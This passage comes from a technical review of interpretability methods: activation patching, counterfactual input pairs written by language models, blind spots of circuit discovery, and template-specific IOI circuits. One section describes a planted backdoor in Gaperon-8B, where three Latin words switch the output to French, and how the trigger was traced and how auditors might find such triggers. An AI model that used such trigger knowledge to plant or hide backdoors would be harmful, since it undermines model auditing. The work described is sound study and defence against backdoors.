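The gains from non-linear methods in the variable track are hard to interpret. To patch a variable, a method maps the activation to a new set of features, replaces some of them and maps the result back. DAS allows only linear maps. A more flexible map might find variables that DAS misses, but it might also perform the algorithm's computation itself instead of finding it in the model.

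In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on the map, a model that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, so a perfect score would not show how the model works. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the variable and choose a new activation that makes the model give the algorithm's answer.

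They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using IOI sentences, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including those before the model began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training. Linear maps approached that accuracy only in the fully trained model.

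In the experiments, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training, so the map had learned something about particular names. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

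Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and in CausalGym, DAS found effects in an untrained model. Researchers using only linear maps would also miss any variable that the model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and recommend a linear one when there is reason to believe the model represents the variable linearly.

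It is unclear how far this criticism applies to the shared task. The team used the additional neural network only in training, so the map the organisers tested may have been much less flexible than those of Sutter and colleagues. The simpler method did about as well, which also suggests that the gains didn't require an extremely flexible map. But the organisers call for more controls to confirm that the features belong to the model. One control would be to run the same methods on a model with random weights. Another would be to test them on new names, which MIB's private IOI set contains, but the team didn't enter the IOI task.

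### Algorithms nobody proposed

The variable track can test only algorithms that someone has written down. If a language model adds numbers without using a carry digit, every method will score poorly when tested on that variable, and researchers can't tell from the scores how the model does add. A low score may mean that the variable doesn't exist in the model or that the methods failed to find it.

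High scores have a similar limit, because they are evidence for only one variable in the proposed algorithm. A model could represent the position of the right option as proposed but work out that position in many ways. In the proposed algorithm, this step is a lookup table from questions to positions.

The circuit track doesn't require an algorithm, but its scores only test whether a method has found the right components, not claims about what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) addresses this gap with a benchmark for circuit explanations. It builds on InterpBench, whose designers know each component's function because they chose it.

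## Can language models write the input pairs?

Researchers use language models to supply words for a template's slots, to mark which parts of differently worded sentences correspond, and to write whole pairs. When a model writes more of the text, the sentences can vary more, but it is harder to guarantee that the two inputs in a pair differ in only one property.

### Words for the slots

ChatGPT wrote part of the word lists for the IOI sentences in *MIB*. There is little risk in this, because a word that doesn't fit its slot is easy to spot and the template still determines what differs between the two inputs. It also adds little variety, since the sentence frames stay the same.

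### Marking the parts that correspond

Methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) usually add up a connection's scores over all token positions. This can hide an important connection, because a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another add up to 0. It can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without cancellation between positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists from different samples of sentences.

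Haklay and colleagues therefore score each position separately, and also score the attention connections between positions. To average these scores over a dataset, they need to know which positions correspond across sentences. Position numbers are enough for the greater-than sentences, which all have the same form. For sentences of varying length, they use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole sentence. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "subject". For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the hand-made schema has nine spans, including one for each name and one for "to the store".

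A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can produce and apply such a schema:

1. Claude reads three groups of five sentences and proposes a schema for each group.
2. It reads all 15 sentences with the three proposals and merges them into one schema.
3. It applies this schema to the 15 sentences, and a script checks that every token belongs to exactly one span and that the spans come in the right order. If Claude fails on 20% of the sentences or more, it starts again.
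4. It applies the accepted schema to the whole dataset. The researchers drop sentences that fail the script's check, and accept the run if at least 90% pass.

The score of a connection from span A to span B is then

score(A → B) = (1/n) Σₓ Σᵢⱼ scoreₓ(i → j)

for n sentences x, where i is a token in A and j a token in B. If the three tokens of "to the store" contribute 0.1, 0 and 0.5, the span contributes 0.6 in that sentence. To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues translate it back into tokens, so a connection between two spans becomes a connection between all of their tokens.

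Scores can still cancel within a span, so the span boundaries matter. In the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span, although only the last two determine which end years are valid. Small circuits found with this schema were less faithful than those found with a human-designed one. The researchers then used gradients to mark the tokens to which the target model's output was most sensitive, and told Claude to give frequently marked tokens their own spans. With these marks, Claude separated the century from the last two digits, as the human designers had done.

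The main tests measured faithfulness as how often a circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. They covered IOI, greater-than and Winobias, a dataset for measuring gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. Position-specific circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than ordinary EAP circuits, and orders of magnitude fewer for greater-than. Part of this gain comes from how connections are counted, because an ordinary circuit must include a connection at every position or at none. Circuits based on Claude's schemas with the sensitivity marks were about as faithful as those based on human schemas, and slightly more faithful for Llama-3-8B on IOI.

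In the runs behind these results, between 92.4% and 100% of Claude's applications passed the script's check. On average, 81.5% to 100% of the spans matched those that a person marked with the same schema. Single runs were less reliable, and in three attempts on one set of IOI sentences, 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of the applications passed. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the required rate.

The method has not yet been shown to handle freely written text, because all three datasets came from templates (15 for IOI, one for greater-than and 33 for Winobias). A schema requires spans to appear in the same order in every sentence, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the IOI data by which name comes first. The two inputs of a pair must still have the same number of tokens. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the scoring method to pairs of varying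 length without a schema, by counting positions from the end of the prompt. This aligns the endings, but not necessarily the content before them.

A schema also doesn't determine what the counterfactual input should change. WinoBias allows several counterfactuals, and each would isolate a different part of the mechanism. Haklay and colleagues avoided choosing between them by replacing activations with averages over all types of prompt.

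### From edited reviews to pairs for patching

Researchers first generated counterfactual text to study models' outputs rather than their internal computation. For *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to rewrite sentences according to codes such as "negation" or "delete", and people labelled the results. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had crowdworkers edit restaurant reviews to change the opinion on one aspect, such as the food or the service. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues had large language models write the edits, and used CEBaB's human edits to test the resulting explanations.

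Pairs used for patching must meet further conditions. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) sets three requirements for its datasets. The prompt must contain everything needed to answer, changing the instruction must reverse the answer, and the changed instruction must line up with the original token by token.

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used GPT-4o-mini to build pairs for understanding how two statements relate, a task that templates handle poorly. In their example, "Bob is hungry, so" calls for "he goes to the canteen", while "Bob is hungry, but" calls for "the canteen is closed". The first statement and its original continuation come from texts in which linguists have marked such relations. GPT-4o-mini receives the first statement, a new connective and a definition of the new relation, and writes a continuation that fits. The target model then chooses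 between the two continuations.

With five alternative connectives for each relation, this produced 27,754 pairs. Miao and Kan discarded pairs whose two continuations were too similar. One author read 40 of the pairs and found all of them valid. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate error rate. If 7% of the pairs were faulty, or almost 2,000 pairs, a random sample of 40 would still contain no faulty pair about 5% of the time.

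They used these pairs to find circuits in GPT-2 medium. For most relations, about 0.2% of the model's connections were enough for roughly 90% faithfulness. The IOI circuit levelled off at around 50%, so the task seems to require more than general next-word prediction.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied why models decline to answer. Their generator, Kimi-K3, turns an existing question or request into a template and replaces one part with a phrase of the same type from another dataset. To make a question ambiguous, it can also remove the detail that makes the question clear. The table gives an example for each reason to decline, with the number of pairs before and after checking.

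| Reason to decline | Should be answered | Should be declined | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | 1,200 | 1,199 |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | 1,000 | 767 |
| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | 500 | 377 |

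A script first rejected pairs with the wrong length, too little similarity or leftover placeholders. Kimi-K3 then judged whether each remaining pair differed only as intended and whether both versions had the right label. Kimi-K3 had also written the pairs, so the high yields are not evidence of a low error rate.

Itai and colleagues also compared the close pairs in their generated set with questions collected independently for each class. They computed the difference in means between the two classes from Qwen3-4B's activations on 64 pairs, then added this direction to the model's activations or subtracted it. For all three reasons, directions from the generated pairs had a larger effect on how often the model declined than directions from the independently collected questions. The evidence for patching is indirect, since the experiment adds a direction instead of swapping activations. The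 test questions also came from the generated set, which may have favoured directions computed from similar pairs.

### How generated pairs fail

A common failure is that a second property changes along with the intended one. If a prompt about picking a lock is paired with one about planning meals, the topic changes as well as the harmfulness, so a patch between the two prompts could work because it transfers the topic rather than the harmfulness. Pairing "pick a lock" with "install a lock" would keep the topics more similar.

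*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies two checks for this problem to edited conversations used to test explanations of a model's behaviour. In the first, a language model flags edits that also change something else, and about 90% of the edits passed. In the second, an agent makes the edit again from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and tests whether the effect recurs. About 90% of the claims passed this check. The first check takes one model call per pair, while the second needs a new edit and new runs of the target model. Repeating an edit reveals when an effect came from accidental wording, but not when it came from a property that always changes with the intended one.

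Another failure is a wrong label, where people would not give the answer that the researcher expects. Asking a language model to check the labels is much cheaper than asking people. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested replacing people with models on existing grammar pairs, including 348 from BLiMP that had each been judged by about 20 people. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the judges preferred the sentence labelled as acceptable. The table shows how many such labels each checker found and how often it agreed with the majority of the remaining judges.

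| Checker | Doubtful labels found | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 87% |
| Majority of five people | 44% | 93% |
| Language models choosing the better sentence | 9–20% | 94–95% |
| Language models rating each sentence separately | 38–52% | 81–90% |

The high agreement of the models that chose a sentence is misleading because only about 5% of the labels are doubtful. A checker that accepted every label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time. The detection rates are also imprecise because there are only 19 doubtful pairs. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models that chose a sentence found 38% to 46% of the doubtful labels, close to the 50% found by one person.

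The checkers' mistakes also made the models under test look more accurate. Tang and Qu ran ten open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that their main language-model checker flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting all flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In a patching study, this kind of filter could leave mainly pairs that the target model handles easily and hide how its mechanism breaks down on the others. Tang and Qu recommend that people review the flagged pairs. In their data, a panel of three people balanced missed errors and false alarms better than any language model, but it would need to make 3,000 judgements for 1,000 pairs.

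Differences in length are the easiest failure to detect, because a script can count the tokens with almost no computation. Requiring equal lengths limits the possible edits, though, and researchers have to repeat the check for every target model with a different tokenizer. For example, removing "2006" from the question about *Casino Royale* shortens the prompt. Itai and colleagues could accept such pairs because they used only the activation at the final token. A study that patches every position would have to replace "2006" with text that has the same number of tokens.

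Stereotyped wording is harder to measure. Miao and Kan noticed that GPT-4o-mini seldom used rare words and tended to write simple sentences. Given "yep saturday's looking promising" followed by "because", it wrote that the weather forecast predicted sunshine. They had asked the model for an obvious relation, so the plain style was partly deliberate. One of them also wrote 65 continuations by hand, five per relation, and the circuits performed similarly on these. This comparison takes hours of writing and can detect only large differences.

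The generator's tendencies can also affect comparisons between models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. All three receive the same pairs of responses, which come from the medical model, and the paper acknowledges that this may introduce bias. Generating a second set from another model would show whether the comparison depends on the source, and would take roughly as much work as the first set.

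Finally, the target model may not show the behaviour even when a pair is sound, as with GPT-2 small on most of the tasks in *MIB*. Researchers can test for this by running the model once on each input. They can then discard the pairs on which it fails, as Haklay and colleagues did for IOI, but the findings will apply only to prompts that the model gets right.

Miao and Kan trained the model instead. After GPT-2 medium had learned the task format, it chose the right continuation for 46% of the original prompts and 58% of the counterfactual ones. Further training on separate pairs of the same kind raised both figures to 80%. The circuits they found in the trained model may not exist in the original GPT-2.

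### Variety without losing control

Generated pairs can cover more topics and sentence structures than a few templates. The pairs in *Discursive Circuits* include newspaper sentences and chat messages from players of a board game, and range from a few words to long clauses. But most of this variety comes from the people who wrote the original texts, and the continuations written by GPT-4o-mini are more uniform.

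The design also limits problems caused by the generator's style. Both inputs contain both continuations and differ only in the connective, so their style is the same. This would not be true if a language model had written one input and a person the other. When only a script makes the change, a researcher can let a language model vary the surrounding text freely without losing control over the difference between the inputs.

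Style can still influence which option the target model chooses. In the newspaper data, the connectives "and", "while" and "in short" occur only in original prompts, so the right answer after them is always the continuation written by a person. A model trained on such examples could learn to choose the less machine-like option after "and". The model's accuracy was above 90% for the relation marked by "and", compared with about 80% for most others. Miao and Kan attribute this to "and" marking a default relation that is easy to model. Using generated text for both options would help distinguish the two explanations.

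### From specification to accepted pair

The following made-up example adapts a task from *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, in which a model names the person who wants to go to a certain place.

1. **Specification.** A short passage mentions two people and the place each wants to visit, and a question names one of the places. Changing the place in the question must change the answer. All names and places must be single tokens for the target model.
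2. **Draft.** A language model writes: "Anna could hardly wait to see Rome. Paul had already booked a flight to Cairo." A script adds "Who wants to go to Rome?" to make the base input, and the same question about Cairo to make the counterfactual input.
3. **Format.** The script confirms that the inputs have equal length and differ in one token.
4. **Behaviour.** The target model gives "Anna" the higher logit for Rome and "Paul" the higher logit for Cairo.
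5. **Label.** A reader rejects the draft, because Paul may be travelling for work. The language model changes the second sentence to "Paul was just as keen to see Cairo", and the new pair passes all the checks.

The accepted pair still changes both the name in the answer and whether that person comes first or second in the passage. To change only the name, the script can make another counterfactual input by swapping "Anna" and "Paul" in the passage and keeping the question about Rome. The answer is then "Paul", who now comes first.

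The order of the checks affects their cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of drafts pass the format check, 70% of the remainder pass the behaviour check and 85% of those pass the label check. Then 1,000 drafts yield

1,000 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 536 pairs

and people have to read 630 drafts. If they checked the labels before the behaviour, they would have to read 900. But the cheaper order also removes 270 drafts that nobody has read. Reading a sample of these would show whether the behaviour check mostly removed faulty passages or valid ones that the target model finds difficult.

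## What goes undetected when the pairs do not vary it?

Even a pair of inputs that passes every check can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Let a(b) and a(c) be a component's activations on the base and counterfactual inputs. Patching replaces a(b) with a(c). If the two are equal, the replacement changes nothing, so the effect e(b, c) is exactly zero. If this holds for every pair in a family, the average effect is also zero, no matter how many pairs there are.

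A component that has the same value on both inputs may still be essential. Suppose a model's logit difference is g × x, where x is +1 on the base input and −1 on the counterfactual input, while g is 3 on both. The logit differences are then 3 and −3. Patching x changes the base logit difference from 3 to −3, a normalised effect of 1. Patching g replaces 3 with 3 and has no effect, although the model would have no preference if g were 0.

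A second family of pairs can detect a component that the first misses. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual inputs change only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching it has no effect. If they change "Nobel", patching the head removes the answer.

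Faithfulness scores also miss components whose activations are the same for both inputs in a pair, as happens in the opening clause of the IOI pairs in *MIB*. Edge attribution patching misses them too, because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two activations, which is zero.

### Causes that can replace each other

A component can have no effect even if its activation does change. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so removing them one at a time identifies neither as a cause.

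Two components in a model can form an OR gate of this kind. Suppose each outputs 1 on one input and 0 on the other, and a later component outputs 1 if it receives at least one 1. The table gives the later component's output for both choices of base input.

| Patched components | Base input where both output 1 | Base input where both output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
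| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Patching either component alone has no effect with the first choice and the full effect with the second. In an AND gate, where the later component needs both signals, the results are reversed. Mueller therefore recommends testing both directions, which doubles the number of patched runs.

More varied inputs can also help. In another of Mueller's examples, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both lead the model to predict country names. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, patching either component may have little effect. Prompts with only one kind of term would show what each component contributes.

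It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up. Researchers had already found backup heads, which have no visible effect until the main head is disabled. Backup heads make the main head look less important, but in a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the other 30% remained visible.

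Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for OR gates in GPT-2 small on IOI. They searched for circuits by patching in both directions, and classified a connection as part of an OR gate if it appeared only when they patched from the intact input into the corrupted one. As expected, removing one of these connections changed the output little. Almost all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function.

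Chen and colleagues then compared circuits found using the usual single direction with circuits found using both, keeping the number of connections equal. Both were about equally faithful, but removing the circuits found using both directions damaged performance more. The faithfulness scores therefore did not reveal that the usual circuits lacked redundant parts. The classification into gates is less certain, because it can go wrong when the search in one direction returns many more connections than in the other.

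A much larger model may provide an example. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", patched in activations from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would several small effects that add up, because a weak push toward another word may not be enough to change the rhyme.

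### Effects that stop short of the output or cancel

The other problem Mueller describes is that the first event in a chain of causes may make no difference to the final outcome. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component can influence a second that influences the output, even though the first makes no difference to the output.

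Changing what the experiment measures can reveal such components. A previous study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found a sparse-autoencoder feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item, but no earlier features leading to it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring that feature's activation instead of the logit difference. The new circuit led from features for single numbers to features for sequences of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences. It also contained features that respond to numbers in a particular citation format, which may reflect the dataset more than counting.

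Averaging can hide effects that reach the output. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit of whichever name comes first in an IOI sentence. In "Mary and John … John", it adds 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John. In "John and Mary … John", it subtracts 1. Patching from the second sentence into the first has an effect of −2, and patching the other way has an effect of +2. The average effect is zero in a family with equal numbers of pairs in each direction. Balancing the name order removes a model's fixed preference for one name from the average, but it can also remove a real effect.

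Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |Σ e(b, c)| / Σ |e(b, c)|

The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of +2 and −2 give 1 − 0/4 = 1, while +3 and −1 give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancel on IOI pairs, so they average the absolute values. But random variation then no longer cancels either, so a component whose effects are pure noise still gets a positive score.

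### Rare conditions

Adding more varied prompts is an obvious remedy for properties that never vary, but random sampling rarely includes unusual ones. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, the probability that a sample of 1,000 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

A 95% chance of including the trigger at least once requires about 30,000 prompts. Even then, the trigger has to be absent from the counterfactual input, or the component that detects it will have the same activation in both runs. And if one pair in 1,000 has an effect of 1 and the rest have none, the average effect is only 0.001.

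Mueller recommends diverse datasets partly because they make components that matter for only a few inputs less likely to pass the threshold for inclusion in a circuit. This helps when describing a model's common behaviour, but the threshold may exclude the components of interest to an auditor, who examines a model for behaviour nobody has described.

Kulumba and colleagues studied a trigger they knew in advance. The developers of Gaperon-8B had trained the model to switch from English to French after three particular Latin words, which make up nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues added these words to 100 English prompts. For contrast, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise or with those of common English words, or shuffled its nine tokens. The model preferred French after 98% of the prompts with the intact trigger and 12% of those with shuffled tokens.

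These contrasts made it possible to trace the signal through the model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather it at the last token, and the MLP in the final layer accounts for about 62% of the switch to French. No head in the early layers contributes more than about 3%.

Pairs of ordinary English and French sentences might not have revealed this mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on such sentences, and the probes classified the triggered prompts as English in layers 17 to 26. But replacing the last token's activation in any layer with one from a corrupted prompt removed the switch, so the signal was present there in a form the probes did not detect.

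An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write these contrasts. They could instead run the unpatched model on a large amount of text, look for unexpected outputs, and build pairs around the prompts that produced them. This takes only one run per prompt, but the three Latin words may never occur together in the sample, and the auditor has to recognise the behaviour as unusual. An approximate match can be enough, since five of the six word orders caused the switch in at least 96% of cases and the sixth in 70%.

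### Many prompts, few contrasts

A large dataset can contain little independent evidence if many of its prompts share a template. Let n be the number of prompts, m the number per template, and ρ the correlation between the effects of two prompts from the same template. The effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 100 prompts from each of 10 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 48, so the average is as uncertain as one from 48 independent prompts. Adding names or objects to the same templates hardly helps, because the effective size can't exceed 10/0.2 = 50. With 10 prompts from each of 100 templates, it would be about 357.

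If the standard deviation of the effects is half their mean, as it is for many connections in GPT-2 small, the standard error is about 7% of the mean, instead of the 1.6% that 1,000 independent prompts would give. The 7% figure applies to conclusions about other templates of the same kind. For an average over only these ten templates, the effective sample size is the full 1,000 prompts.

Ma and Rui took this into account in their study of rhymes, which used only five pairs of prompts. Each pair changes the rhyme word to one with a similar meaning, such as "grief" to "pain", and they drew 20 samples from the model for each pair. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole pairs rather than single outputs. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the full activation at the line break in layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The rates for single pairs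 ranged from 40% to 90%.

Treating the 100 samples as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 53% to 72%. The interval from resampling the pairs may still be too narrow, because resampling can only recombine the five pairs that Ma and Rui chose.

The problem is more serious for results of zero. In Gemma-3 4B and 12B, patching a single layer at the line break never changed the rhyme, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 because resampling five zeros can only give zero. Even if the patch worked for 45% of all suitable pairs, it would fail on all five randomly chosen pairs about 5% of the time. The evidence that these models don't use the line break in this way is therefore weaker than the interval suggests.

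### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard the prompts that a model gets wrong. This makes sense if they want to explain how the model succeeds, but it removes the inputs where the causes of failure have the most influence.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on closing one to four parentheses in a line of code. Each of the four answers is a single token in all seven models. Every model was perfect at closing one or two parentheses, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% on four. Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly would therefore remove every four-parenthesis prompt for GPT-2. A component that promotes a single parenthesis regardless of the context would look helpful on the remaining prompts.

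The models failed even though they had components that favoured the right answer. Rai and colleagues ranked attention heads by how reliably they promoted the right number of parentheses, then multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. They conclude that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, not because the models lack a suitable mechanism.

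The experiment shows that strengthening a few heads is enough to correct the answer. It gives less direct evidence of which components cause the errors, because Rai and colleagues didn't correct the errors by removing the unreliable components. They also took all their prompts from simple templates, and they acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the improvement.

A dataset can also include failures by design. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why instructions to avoid a word can backfire, patches 250 prompts, half of them failures and half successes where enough of both exist. If a model normally fails on 5% of prompts, an equal mix gives failures ten times their normal weight, so a single average over the sample would misrepresent the usual mechanism. Separate averages for failures and successes avoid this.

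### Combining results across families

The circuits found with several families can be combined by taking their union, which contains every component found in at least one family, or their intersection, which contains only those found in all of them. The table shows made-up effects of three components in three families of equal size. A component enters a family's circuit if its effect is at least 0.2 in either direction.

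| Component | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Pooled mean | In the union | In the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

The pooled mean doesn't distinguish A, which matters everywhere, from B, which matters in one family, and it misses C. It also depends on the sizes of the families. If Family 1 supplied 80% of the pairs, B's mean would be 0.72. Kulumba and colleagues may have found a similar case in the attention output of layer 17, which accounted for 22% of the switch to French on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. They suspect that this output matters strongly for only some prompts.

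Reporting each family separately preserves these differences but can hide a small effect that all families share. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.05 in each of four families, with a standard error of 0.04. None of the four results is distinguishable from zero on its own. Pooling them halves the standard error to 0.02, so the effect is 2.5 times its standard error.

Taking the union of the components found in each family keeps those that work only under particular conditions, but it also adds false positives. If each of 1,000 irrelevant components has a 1% chance of passing the threshold in any one family, the union over ten families will include about 96 of them. The union also doesn't show which components work together. Circuits can differ between prompts, so the union may not describe what the model does on any single prompt.

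An intersection excludes nearly all of these false positives but loses real components. If each family has an 80% chance of detecting a component that matters in all of them, only about 11% of such components will appear in all ten. Intersections also discard redundant parts. In the classification by Chen and colleagues, connections in AND gates appear in only one direction of patching and connections in OR gates only in the other, so the intersection of the two circuits retains neither. Rai and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two ways of ranking heads in Pythia-6.9b. Amplifying the one head that both methods selected didn't help, but amplifying the four others from either list raised accuracy to about 100%.

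Researchers can also report the worst case for a finished circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. The greater-than circuit had no significant failures and was more robust than the circuits for IOI and for docstrings, which describe functions in code. The worst case can reveal failures that an average hides, but it doesn't show how common they are, and a single faulty prompt can determine it. It also covers only the inputs tested, so a circuit that leaves out the components for the Latin trigger could have a perfect worst-case score on prompts without it.

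## When does a finding describe the template instead of the task?

All prompts from one template share a sentence structure, so a circuit found on them may cover only one of the ways the model does the task, and researchers may mistake it for the whole mechanism. They may also make the opposite error, concluding that the model uses two mechanisms because they found different circuits on two kinds of prompt, when only the words or the sample differ.

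### The IOI circuit on altered sentences

The published account of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small describes a simple algorithm that rules out the repeated name and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that repeat both names. They started from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause to make the DoubleIO version. The TripleIO version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench".

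The right answer is still Mary in both DoubleIO and TripleIO. In DoubleIO both names occur twice, so ruling out repeated names leaves neither. In TripleIO Mary occurs three times and John twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should output John. The table shows the average logit difference between the right and wrong names on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

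| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Each extra "Mary" weakened the full model's preference for the right name but didn't reverse it. On DoubleIO, the model still favoured Mary with about 89% confidence. So repetition matters, as the algorithm implies, but the model must also use something else to tell the names apart.

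The circuit did better than the full model on both variants because of how researchers test circuits, so the result isn't evidence of excellent generalisation. They replace everything outside the circuit with average activations. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the subject (S2), here the second "John". The test therefore blocks the signal from the repeated "Mary", and the circuit can only rule out John. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

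They then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original one and added only connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The same heads therefore matter beyond the original template, but the algorithm is specific to it because it depends on exactly one name occurring twice.

### A circuit for every prompt

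The original IOI templates also differ among themselves, and a circuit averaged over them could merge several mechanisms into one. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, uses a single run of the model and no counterfactual input. It works backwards from the answer:

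1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the right name.
2. Take an attention head among them and the token it attends to. The head computes its attention by comparing tokens through a fixed matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into pairs of directions.
3. Estimate how much each earlier component contributes to this attention along each direction. Remove the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become connections in the circuit.
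4. Repeat this for the heads that supplied the signals, until no earlier attention remains to explain.

Franco and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each of the 15 templates in each name order, 3,000 in total, and traced the ones that the model answered correctly. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements that two circuits share divided by the number of distinct elements across the two. An element here is a connection together with the direction that carries the signal. Two circuits with 10 elements each, 6 of them shared, have an overlap of 6/14 ≈ 0.43.

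The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split by whether the subject or the indirect object comes first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by the wording of the template and showed little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor had a strong influence, and circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the dataset as a whole. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single IOI circuit.

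The groups were clearest when the comparison included the directions of the signals as well as the connections. One of GPT-2's name mover heads appears in the typical circuits for both name orders, but the signals it receives in the two have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. In other cases, different heads carry nearly the same signal in the two circuits.

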